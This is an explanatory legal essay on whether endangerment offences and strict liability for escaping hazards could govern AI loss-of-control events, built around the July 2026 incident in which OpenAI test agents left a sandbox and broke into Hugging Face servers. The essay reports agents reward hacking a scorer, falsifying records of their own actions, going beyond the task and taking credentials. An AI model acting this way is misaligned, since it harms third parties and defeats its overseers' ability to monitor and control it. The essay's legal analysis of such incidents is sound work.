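# Endangerment Offences and Strict Liability for Escaping Hazards as Legal Models for AI Loss of Control

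## What is a loss-of-control event, and why might the law respond before anyone is hurt?

Loss of control is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, and neither can direct or stop it at that moment. Most of the law that might apply to such an event starts from a result, such as a death, an injury or damage. Two older branches of law start from a risk or an escape instead. Endangerment offences are crimes of creating a risk of harm, and they are complete even if the harm never comes. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, makes the keeper of a dangerous thing liable for the damage when it escapes, without proof that the keeper was careless.

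Judges and legislatures developed endangerment offences and strict liability for escaping hazards with physical dangers in mind. It was a hypothetical question whether either suits an AI system that escapes its developer's control until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's servers. Nobody was hurt, and the American state laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents probably did not apply.

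### Agents and sandboxes

A chatbot replies with text, but an agent can also run programs, open files and send requests over a network until it finishes a task or runs out of time. One model can run thousands of agents at once, each working on its own copy of a task. Agents often reach a goal in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, mentions agents that deleted data they should not have touched, renamed files to mislead human testers and hid what they had done. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says AI developers had long expected an escape of this kind.

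Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their agents for dangerous abilities before release. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from reaching anything outside it. The sandbox matters most in tests of hacking ability. To learn the most that the model can do, the developer switches off the filters that would normally block an attack, so only the isolation is left to keep an attack from reaching outside systems.

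### Civil and criminal, fault and strict

In a civil case, the claimant is someone who has suffered a loss or, sometimes, a public authority. The court can award compensation or order the defendant to stop, and the claimant ordinarily has to show only that the alleged facts are more likely than not to be true. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction leads to a sentence, which for a company is mainly a fine.

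The law recognises different degrees of fault. People act intentionally when they mean to cause a result, recklessly when they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligently when they take less care than a reasonable person would have. Strict liability does not require proof of any of these. It exists in both civil and criminal law. Most claims over accidents require carelessness, but some do not. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, though legislatures have created many strict liability offences in fields such as food safety and pollution.

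Strict liability under *Rylands* does not require fault, but it does require damage. To prove an endangerment offence, a prosecutor need not show that anyone was hurt but usually must show that the defendant was reckless. So neither model, as it stands, creates a duty that arises from the escape alone.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets online for public use. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. It did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

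According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had begun two months earlier, in May, when an agent on a training task could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking for it in an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet from environments that should have had no access, and an internal team noticed part of this around the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the shared service down. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

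The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that some tasks had no solution. On 8 July, agents stuck on tasks like these set up a new message board inside the test environment. Agents also found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software and used it to reach the open internet. OpenAI then invited three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, who had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from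 11 to 13 July.

No human had told the agents to interact with Hugging Face. OpenAI at first thought they wanted the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the written reasoning that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. The agents could already produce the codes, but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Some of their reasoning described the attack as outside the scope of the task, but they continued.

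Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first, through an alarm system that uses AI to sort security signals, and its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's alarm went off over odd activity in its research network, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a computing cluster. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its clean-up, and the two companies realised, twelve days after the agents reached the internet, that they were probably investigating the same event.

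The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken credentials, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They had copied some private test data into a public dataset. They had also used other people's accounts on four further services, two of them only to read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records no evidence of tampering with the models, datasets and applications that the public uses, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Most of what the two companies have described is exposed secrets and response costs, meaning money spent on stopping, containing or cleaning up after an escape, such as rebuilding servers, replacing keys and hiring outside forensic specialists.

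The agents plainly acted outside their limits, but the other half of the definition of loss of control, whether OpenAI could have directed or stopped them, is harder to judge. In one sense it could have at any time, since it began shutting down the test runs soon after the alert of 19 July. But while the attack on Hugging Face was under way, nobody at OpenAI had connected the agents with it, so nobody knew there was anything to stop. The June episode looks different because staff saw agents breaking their limits, could have stopped them, and let them run. That is closer to not using control than to losing it. A legal rule based on loss of control would need to settle which of these cases it covers.

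Nearly all of these facts come from OpenAI or from investigators it allowed in. Wijk and colleagues worked on its premises for six days and focused mostly on the week ending 13 July. They agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information, and they did not examine the company's own investigation or planned remedies. Hugging Face described the same weekend intrusion before it knew who was responsible, so the basic outline is well supported. Much less is known about what OpenAI's staff understood in May and June. Any liability based on fault would depend mainly on that understanding, and evidence of it may emerge in the lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November 2026.

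### Why the reporting laws probably did not apply

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are US state laws that require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". All three define that term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). In California, developers must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025).

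Four kinds of event qualify. In the Californian text, which is available in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, they are in substance:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, with death, injury or loss of property as the result;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
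- deception of the developer by its own model, on further conditions.

Section 1107 is in the part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers. The chapter on reporting has the same four categories, except that its weights category covers only death and bodily injury. That difference doesn't matter here, because nobody has reported any theft of weights. The catastrophe category applies only above a casualty threshold, which Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or property damage above $1 billion. Loss of control is listed by name, but it counts only when somebody is hurt.

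The remaining case is deception. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to "subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place. Deception during a test that was meant to provoke it doesn't count, and the deception must also show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the agents had deceived anyone. The agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and nothing public at that point showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports remove much of that doubt. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications that worked. It is still arguable whether the agents deceived "the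 frontier developer", because the target was a scoring program, but the scorer and the records both belonged to OpenAI.

Readers disagree about the scope of the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the wording favours their reading. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target inside a sealed environment. As far as anyone has disclosed, it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company or the falsifying of logs.

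The case for reporting is weakest on the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena observe that almost any gain in capability makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, and that an incident with no injuries and limited financial loss is far from mass casualties. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions without human direction. A prosecutor or regulator could quote that against the company, but would still have to connect a raid on a dataset host to fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and explain what the increase is measured against.

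The local news site Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting. The evidence of falsified records became public sixteen days later, so his answer may not settle the deception element. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also judge, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, that the incident probably fell short of the threshold in all three states.

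The European Union's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The July events meet this definition only if the loss of data and credentials counts as serious property harm or as a breach of rights such as data protection. The Act also largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A voluntary code of practice for developers goes further by treating a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model as reportable.

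The 2025 version of New York's bill made the "escape" of a model, or the loss of human control over it, reportable if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. New York's Act now uses California's definition instead. OpenAI has since moved some way back towards the older approach. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it asked for SB 53 to reach models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), likewise concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

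### Why act before the harm

The argument for requiring reports before anyone is hurt is mostly about information. Arnold and Llerena object that, under the present definition, a developer must work out whether there was deception and how much the risk has grown before it has any duty to report, even though the purpose of a report is to find those things out. If the law requires reports only after mass casualties, a government will also learn little from them that it doesn't already know from the news.

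Imposing liability needs stronger reasons than requiring a form to be sent to a state office. One reason is that the harm a developer causes can depend on luck. The July agents were trying to get a better score on a test. If agents with the same abilities, in the same badly sealed environment, had gone looking for something on a hospital's network, the developer's conduct up to that point would have been identical, but people might have died. A rule that considers only consequences treats the two developers as if they had behaved differently. Another reason is time. OpenAI had signs of trouble in late May and a clear alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty that took effect at either point would have begun while there was still an attack to prevent, though it is impossible to know whether anyone would have acted on it. Finally, compensation after the event works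 only if the defendant can pay and money can help the victims, and neither is safe to assume for harm on the scale of the catastrophe category.

Other hazardous industries follow rules that apply before an accident affects the public. Toner points to chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, where oversight covers what happens inside the building as well as what leaves it.

There are objections to responding this early. Most escapes may be trivial, and a rule that treats them all as wrongs would then waste a lot of effort. The public also learned of this one only because two companies chose to disclose it, and a company that is liable for every escape has a reason to look less hard for them. The June episode showed that it is hard to say when control is lost, and this would be a bigger problem in a criminal court, where defendants are entitled to know in advance what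 the law forbids.

### Four points at which a rule can attach

A legal rule has to attach to something that happened, and in a case like this there are four candidates.

| Point of attachment | What must have happened | Familiar example | The July incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky conduct | Someone did a thing that carries an unjustified risk, or that the law forbids as usually dangerous | Driving drunk on an empty road | OpenAI resumes hacking tests on 7 July, days after agents had compromised the same environment |
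| Escape | The dangerous thing got out of its keeper's control | A dog loose in a street where the law requires a leash | Agents reach the open internet on 8 July |
| Danger to someone | A particular person, or their property, was actually at risk | A car that misses a pedestrian by inches | Agents hold 14 working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July |
| Harm | Someone suffered injury or loss | A collision | Agents take data and credentials between 11 and 13 July |

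A rule that attaches to escape has an event trigger, which is met when a specified event happens, whether or not harm follows. By contrast, a casualty threshold is met only when harm reaches a certain amount.

Real rules often combine these points. *Rylands* requires an escape and then damage. The deception category in the state laws requires both an event and danger, because its wording refers to catastrophic risk, and the July incident most probably fails the danger condition. Danger in this sense does not cover every kind of loss. Most endangerment offences concern danger to life or limb, and on what is publicly known, the agents that broke into Hugging Face put neither at risk.

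## When does criminal law punish a danger that has hurt no one?

Criminal law mainly uses two kinds of offence, inchoate and endangerment, against people who have not yet caused any harm. Inchoate offences are steps towards another crime, namely attempting it, agreeing with someone to commit it (conspiracy) and asking someone to commit it (solicitation). Endangerment offences don't depend on what the defendant was trying to achieve, so only they are much use against accidents.

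### Why the law of attempt misses accidents

Suppose an engineer knows that a sandbox leaks but tests an AI agent's hacking ability in it anyway because a release date is close. The agent gets out and spends an hour inside a hospital's network before someone cuts it off. By luck, no patient is harmed. If the engineer had let the agent out to kill a patient, she could be guilty of attempted murder. But she wanted test results and hoped the agent would stay contained, so she was not attempting a crime. If her manager agreed to the test or asked her to run it, that would not be conspiracy or solicitation either, because both of them intended only a test.

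Some American law is slightly wider than this. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a model statute that many states have copied in part. The Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, adopted it in 1962. Its attempt provision covers people who believe that their act will cause the forbidden result, even if that is not their purpose. The engineer still falls outside it, because she knew that someone might die but didn't believe that someone would.

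The philosopher R. A. Duff (2005) explains the gap in *Criminalizing Endangerment* by treating attempts as failed attacks. An attacker who misses has failed to do what he set out to do, whereas someone who merely endangers others doesn't aim to harm them and may be relieved when nothing happens. Duff thinks an attack is wrong because it is hostile to its victim, while culpable endangerment is wrong because it shows a lack of proper care for the people put at risk. That makes recklessness the natural kind of fault for endangerment offences, but not a logically necessary one. People can create a danger without realising it, so a legislature could impose strict liability for endangerment.

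Legislatures have mostly dealt with reckless risk-taking by writing endangerment offences rather than by extending the law of attempt, as the law professor Michael Cahill describes in the *University of Colorado Law Review*. Some of these offences are general, others forbid a particular dangerous activity, and many jurisdictions have both kinds. A general offence covers hazards that nobody foresaw, but gives people less idea of what they must avoid.

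### Concrete and abstract endangerment

A concrete endangerment offence requires proof that the conduct put someone in danger. An abstract endangerment offence forbids a type of conduct because it is usually dangerous, and the prosecutor need not show that it was dangerous in the particular case.

German law has both a concrete and an abstract endangerment offence for drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to drive safely and nearly hits a cyclist commits the concrete offence in section 315c of the Criminal Code (available in English translation from the legal publisher juris), which carries up to five years in prison. If the same driver gets home without meeting anyone, only the abstract offence in section 316 applies, and the maximum is one year.

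Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, imagine a driver who takes a blind bend on the wrong side of the road. If a car is coming, the driver has endangered the person in it. If the road is empty, the driver has only risked endangering someone. German theorists would class the second case as abstract endangerment, but English law treats both as dangerous driving.

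In Britain, it is an offence to drive with more than a set proportion of alcohol in the body, however well one drives. Duff and Marshall argue that a driver who knows from tests that she is perfectly safe slightly above the limit neither creates nor takes an unreasonable risk. They say that calling her offence "abstract endangerment" hides this by suggesting that she has endangered people in some weaker sense. They seem right about this driver, and most of the argument over abstract endangerment concerns people like her.

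### What the American offences require

Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" someone else at risk of death or serious injury. The Code counts risk-taking as reckless only if the risk is substantial and ignoring it departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. According to the official commentary, cited by Duff and Marshall, "may place" covers driving recklessly round a blind bend when nobody is there, as well as a near miss. More than two thirds of American states now have an offence of reckless endangerment. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the Code's wording, while the New York offence, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*, applies to conduct that "creates a substantial risk" of serious physical injury. That wording would make the empty-road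 case harder to prosecute in New York.

Neither text explains what a risk is. Someone who knew every fact about the bend would know whether a collision was going to happen and would not need a probability. Risk depends on what a person doesn't know, so the law has to choose whose knowledge counts. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that probability cannot by itself account for most offences modelled on section 211.2. A workable approach is to use the estimate a reasonable person would have made beforehand from the evidence the defendant had. That estimate is fairly easy to make for driving, but harder for a technology with a short accident record.

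Section 220.2 of the Code makes it a felony to cause a catastrophe, whether by fire, flood, explosion, a collapsing building, poison gas, radioactive material or any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage. Recklessly creating a risk of catastrophe by such means is a misdemeanour, even if no catastrophe follows. So is knowingly or recklessly failing to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a catastrophe. That last offence applies to people who know they have a legal duty to act, and to people who did, or agreed to, the act that threatens the catastrophe.

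Pennsylvania has enacted all of this with changes. Risking a catastrophe is a felony there rather than a misdemeanour, according to FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*. The duty to prevent one applies only when the person can act without substantial risk to himself, according to FindLaw's *Failure to prevent catastrophe*.

Pennsylvania's courts have read the risking offence broadly. In 1985 the state's Supreme Court held that defendants were properly convicted for discharging large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. According to ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985), the prosecution had to prove only a risk of widespread injury or damage, and it did not matter that the government had contained much of the pollution.

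The court returned to the offence after Pier 34, on the Delaware River in Philadelphia, collapsed in May 2000 and killed three women. Prosecutors charged the owner and the operator with risking a catastrophe, among other crimes. The trial judge dismissed that charge, and an appeal court agreed. Stevens dissented in *Commonwealth v. Karetny*, relying on an earlier description of the offence as needlessly exposing society to "an extraordinary disaster". Castille (2005), writing for the Supreme Court, sent the charge back for trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pier 34 owner, operator enter pleas, avoid retrial in collapse* (2007) reports that prosecutors withdrew it in return for pleas. The operator admitted involuntary manslaughter and reckless endangerment, and the owner pleaded no contest.

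Pennsylvania law doesn't require harm, but in both of these cases something had already gone visibly wrong. Prosecutors rarely hear about a risk when nothing goes wrong.

Other states have altered the duty to prevent a catastrophe in ways that matter for any rule about lost control. New Jersey's version refers to "widespread injury or damage", which FindLaw's *The New Jersey Code of Criminal Justice 2C § 17-2* defines as serious injury to five or more people, or damage to five homes or to a building that would normally hold at least 25 people. A person can breach the duty by failing to take precautions against harm on that scale, so the threshold covers harm that was risked as well as harm that occurred. Hawaii has an offence of failing to control "widely dangerous means", which applies to people who used the means, agreed to their use, or merely had custody or control of the premises. Negligence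 is enough, according to the official commentary from the Hawaii State Legislature (1972). This is close to a keeper's duty, and it begins while the harm can still be prevented.

### English, German and Austrian offences

English law has no equivalent of section 211.2. When Duff wrote in 2005, endangering someone without injuring them was a crime in England only if a specific offence covered that kind of danger. There are many such offences, including ones about dogs, pollution and workplaces. For dangers to the public at large, section 78 of the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* now comes close to a general offence. It came into force on 28 June 2022 and replaced the judge-made crime of public nuisance.

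A person commits the section 78 offence by intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public or a section of the public, causing such harm, or obstructing the public in the exercise of a public right. Serious harm includes death, injury, disease, loss of or damage to property, and serious annoyance or inconvenience. Defendants escape conviction if they prove that they had a reasonable excuse. An omission counts only if some other law required the person to act, so section 78 does not itself create a duty to contain anything.

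The German Criminal Code has separate offences for particular hazards. Section 308 punishes anyone who causes an explosion and thereby endangers life, limb or valuable property. This is a concrete endangerment offence because someone or something must actually have been at risk. Section 311 covers the release of ionising radiation in breach of regulatory duties. The radiation must be capable of causing harm, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone was in its path. A lesser offence covers negligently releasing radiation while operating a facility, in a way that could cause damage outside the site. This is closer to a containment rule than anything in the Model Penal Code, but it depends on regulators having already set operators' duties.

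Austria has a catch-all offence that covers endangerment by any means. Under JUSLINE's *§ 176 StGB Vorsätzliche Gemeingefährdung*, a person who intentionally endangers the lives or safety of a larger number of people, or other people's property on a large scale, faces one to ten years in prison. Intention in Austrian and German law is broader than purpose because it includes results that a person foresees as possible and accepts.

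| Offence | Danger required | State of mind | Is danger to property enough? | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 211.2 | Conduct that puts, or may put, a person in danger of death or serious injury | Recklessness | No | Up to 1 year |
| Pennsylvania, risking catastrophe | A risk of catastrophe from the use of dangerous means | Recklessness | Yes, if potentially widespread | Up to 7 years |
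| England and Wales, section 78 | A risk of serious harm to the public or a section of it | Intention or recklessness | Yes | Up to 10 years |
| Germany, section 308 | An explosion that actually endangers someone or something | Intention; lower sentences for negligence | Yes, if the property is valuable | At least 1 year; up to 5 or 3 years for negligence |
| Germany, section 311 | A release of radiation capable of causing harm | Intention; a narrower offence for negligence | Yes, if the property is valuable | Up to 5 years; up to 2 for negligence |

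### The case for punishing risk

The best-known argument for punishing a danger that has hurt no one is that luck should not excuse the person who created it, and this applies to arsonists as much as to AI developers. In the English case of *R v Parker*, a lodger set fire to a sofa in a semi-detached house. The neighbours turned out not to be at home, so he argued that he could not have endangered their lives. His argument failed because the offence required only recklessness about whether the fire would endanger life.

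If, for illustration, there was one chance in five that the neighbours were in, and one chance in two that the fire would kill them if they were, then whoever lit it took a one-in-ten chance of killing them. Someone with the same beliefs who lit the same fire next to an occupied house would have taken the same risk. Neither could control whether the neighbours had gone out. If the second person deserves punishment for taking that risk, it is hard to see why the first does not.

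This argument justifies endangerment offences, but it also counts against confining them to concrete endangerment, since whether anyone was actually in danger is a matter of luck too. And requiring proof of actual danger doesn't help people stay within the law, because when they act they often can't know whether anyone is there.

The argument shows only that the lucky and the unlucky deserve the same treatment, so a legislature could also satisfy it by treating the unlucky more leniently. Most legal systems compromise by letting luck affect the size of the sentence more than whether there is a crime at all. German law, for example, punishes a drunk driver on an empty road, but less than one who endangers somebody, and much less than one who kills.

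Duff argues that someone who knowingly exposes others to an unreasonable danger has already wronged them, even if no harm follows, by failing to take their interests seriously. This argument doesn't rely on comparing two defendants. It fits the reckless engineer well but is a poor fit for the careful driver who is slightly over the alcohol limit, because she has checked that she endangers nobody.

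### Objections

The objections usually start from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Duff and Marshall show that writers have used that name for two different ideas. Under what they call the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalize conduct that itself wrongfully causes harm or a danger of harm. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to criminalize conduct if doing so would efficiently prevent harm. Reckless endangerment satisfies both principles, but a strict alcohol limit satisfies only the second, because it deters dangerous drivers by punishing some safe ones as well.

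If preventing harm were enough to justify punishment, almost anything might become a crime. Theorists have worried most about what Andreas von Hirsch calls remote harms, which depend on something else happening after the defendant's conduct. One of his categories is harm that depends on another person's choice, as when someone leaves a gun in a parked car and a thief steals it and shoots somebody. In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Baker argues against holding people criminally liable for what others decide to do. His example is passive begging, which some cities have punished on the theory that it signals to criminals that nobody is policing the area, even though the beggar hurts no one and the criminals make their own decisions.

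That objection is weaker when the intermediary is not a responsible person. Duff and Marshall remark that the owner could not shift the blame so easily if a young child had found the gun. An AI agent is more like the child than the thief in this respect, at least while the law doesn't treat it as a person who can be guilty.

In *Overcriminalization* (2007), Douglas Husak objects to the number and breadth of modern offences. He argues that an offence should reach no further than its purpose requires. He thinks an offence that forbids conduct because it is usually dangerous is justified only if more than half of the people who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. He accepts that such a law will sometimes catch people who know their conduct is safe, because there is no practical way to exempt them, but says legislators should tolerate this only reluctantly.

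In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm. But they worry that preventive offences impose criminal liability ever earlier, at a point when the person might still have changed course. They want principled limits on such offences, including proper proof of fault.

Section 78 gives some support to these worries. It came from a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, to put an old common-law crime into statute. But Doughty Street Chambers' *The use of the new statutory public nuisance offence* cites a press report of at least 201 charges against protesters by the end of 2022, about six months after the offence came into force. Many of those cases probably involved obstruction or inconvenience, not a risk of death or injury, but the figure still shows how prosecutors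 may use a broadly worded offence.

### How defenders reply

Duff and Marshall's reply begins with regulation and only later reaches the criminal law. Suppose a government wants fewer deaths on the road. It could urge people to drive safely, but many would ignore it. It could make dangerous driving a crime, but even conscientious drivers would disagree about how fast is too fast, and overconfident ones would judge themselves safe. Overconfident drivers would also think they could safely ignore published guidelines. So the government sets a fixed limit, knowing it will bind some people who could safely exceed it.

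An exception for drivers who know they are safe would defeat the limit's purpose, because unsafe drivers would rely on it too. The government could exempt people who pass a test, but it would then need a rule requiring the test, and some safe drivers would break that rule too. Duff and Marshall argue that citizens ought to obey the limit if it is a reasonable way of preventing harm. Breaking it is then a wrong against the public even when it endangers nobody, and that gives the state a reason to make it a crime. They say this reason isn't conclusive. A civil penalty or the loss of a licence may work better.

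Several existing rules soften the effect on people who did little wrong or who try to avert the danger they created. Section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code directs courts to dismiss a case if the defendant's conduct neither caused nor threatened the harm that the law was meant to prevent. In German law, a court can reduce the sentence for explosion and radiation offences, and in many cases waive it, if the offender voluntarily averts the danger before substantial damage occurs. If the danger passes for some other reason, an earnest effort to avert it is enough. Such a rule gives someone who has lost control of a hazard a good reason to try to regain it.

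The reply is persuasive for driving, where legislators had decades of crashes to study before they chose a limit, but less so for a new hazard. Duff and Marshall concede that matters are harder when a regulation is badly suited to its aim, since the duty to obey it rests on its being a sensible way to prevent harm. Legislators who don't yet know which conduct is usually dangerous may well draw the line in the wrong place. Until they know more, a prosecutor has to use the general offences and prove that a particular person saw the risk and took it anyway.

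## Could an AI developer be convicted of endangerment today?

Based on what is publicly known, a prosecution of OpenAI for endangerment over the events of July 2026 would probably fail. General endangerment offences mostly concern danger of death or physical injury, whereas the agents took data and credentials. It would also be hard to prove that anyone at the company foresaw such a danger, and harder still to prove that the company itself did. Foresight may become easier to prove, because each new escape makes it less believable that a developer didn't expect one.

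### Was anyone in danger?

California, where OpenAI is based, is one of the minority of American states with no general offence of reckless endangerment. A prosecutor would need grounds to bring the case in a state that has the offence. New York is the obvious candidate because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, but the offence there requires a substantial risk of serious physical injury, and nobody has identified anyone the July agents might have injured. The Model Penal Code's wider wording wouldn't help much, because it also covers only danger of death or serious injury.

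The prosecutor's best answer is that the agents could have attacked a different target, such as a hospital. Hundreds of them took part in the attack with the filters that block hacking switched off, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as the target or ruled out a hospital. But the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored, and they had little reason to search a hospital's network for that. A jury would have to estimate the chance that the agents would endanger people from what OpenAI's staff knew in early July, when almost no earlier escapes had been recorded.

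The incidents reported since then also mostly involve data. In its civil suit against OpenAI, California lists intrusions at the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and says that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Proving danger would be much easier if an escaped agent got into a network that controls machinery by itself. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told a Senate hearing about an AI model that had guided an attacker into such a network at a water facility (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

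Offences that cover damage to property come closer to fitting the July facts. Pennsylvania's offence of risking a catastrophe is one, but a court might hesitate to treat software as a "dangerous means" alongside fire and explosives. The loss was also confined to a few companies, which hardly counts as widespread damage.

If the same events had happened in England, section 78 of the English statute would probably fit best, because a risk of property loss or serious inconvenience is enough. A prosecutor could argue that the agents put a section of the public at risk of losing access to their work, because the agents had working credentials for a platform that many programmers rely on. The agents didn't tamper with the public models, but perhaps they could have. The argument is untested, and the prosecutor would still have to show that someone foresaw the risk.

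### Small chances of very large harm

The greatest fears about losing control of AI concern a small chance of an enormous disaster, whereas most endangerment cases involve a larger chance of harm to a few people. Three cases with invented figures illustrate how such risks can differ. A man fires a gun near a passer-by and has a 1 in 10 chance of killing him. A factory leaks a chemical into a city's water, giving each of a million residents a separate 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. An AI developer runs a test that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people at once.

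| | Gunshot | Chemical leak | AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of death for each person exposed | 10% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Chance that anybody dies | 10% | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

Expected deaths are the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. For the AI test, that is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10, a hundred times the figure for the gunshot, even though the test will almost certainly kill nobody. The leak has the same expected deaths, but the chance that all the residents survive it is only (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

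Whether the test creates a "substantial" risk depends on how the court measures risk. If it measures the risk to each person, that risk is 1 in 100,000, roughly an average American's risk of dying on the roads in a month. If it measures the chance that anybody dies, the leak is plainly dangerous and the test is not. The test is worse than the gunshot only if the court measures expected deaths.

There is some authority for considering the size of the harm. In *People v. Hall* (2000), where one skier killed another in a collision, the Supreme Court of Colorado held that even an unlikely harm can be a substantial risk if it is serious enough. One of its examples was pointing a revolver with a single bullet at someone's head and pulling the trigger, which has a one in six chance of firing. But that is far higher than one in 100,000, and the court had no reason to consider whether a risk of killing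 a million people is more substantial than an equally likely risk of killing one.

The argument for counting expected deaths is that a rule that ignored how many people could die would excuse some of the most dangerous things people do. Few people would accept a badly built dam above a city just because it will probably hold this year. But a test based on expected deaths alone has no minimum probability. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people comes to eight expected deaths, so a prosecutor could make almost any research look criminal by imagining a bad enough outcome.

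The figures would also be guesses. If the true chance of the disaster were 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 100,000, the test's expected deaths would fall from 10 to 0.1, the same as for the gunshot. Nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI escape well enough to distinguish those two probabilities, let alone prove one of them beyond reasonable doubt. The Code's catastrophe offence is aimed at harm on this scale, but it raises the same problem because it requires recklessness, which the Code defines in terms of a substantial risk.

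It may be more useful to ask whether the risk was justified than whether it was substantial. Developers test hacking ability partly for safety, which counts in their favour, but the extra risk of running the test in a leaky sandbox needs its own justification, and the only reason for it may be a deadline. If a week's delay would have removed most of the risk, even a small chance of an enormous harm is hard to defend. English law uses a similar test. Under *R v G* (2003), a person who is aware of a risk, substantial or not, is reckless if taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them.

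### What did the company know?

Recklessness requires that someone was aware of the danger. The warning signs of May and June suggest that some people at OpenAI knew before July that agents could get out, but they don't suggest that those people thought anyone could be hurt. If staff sincerely but carelessly believed that the repairs made before testing resumed had solved the problem, they were negligent, not reckless.

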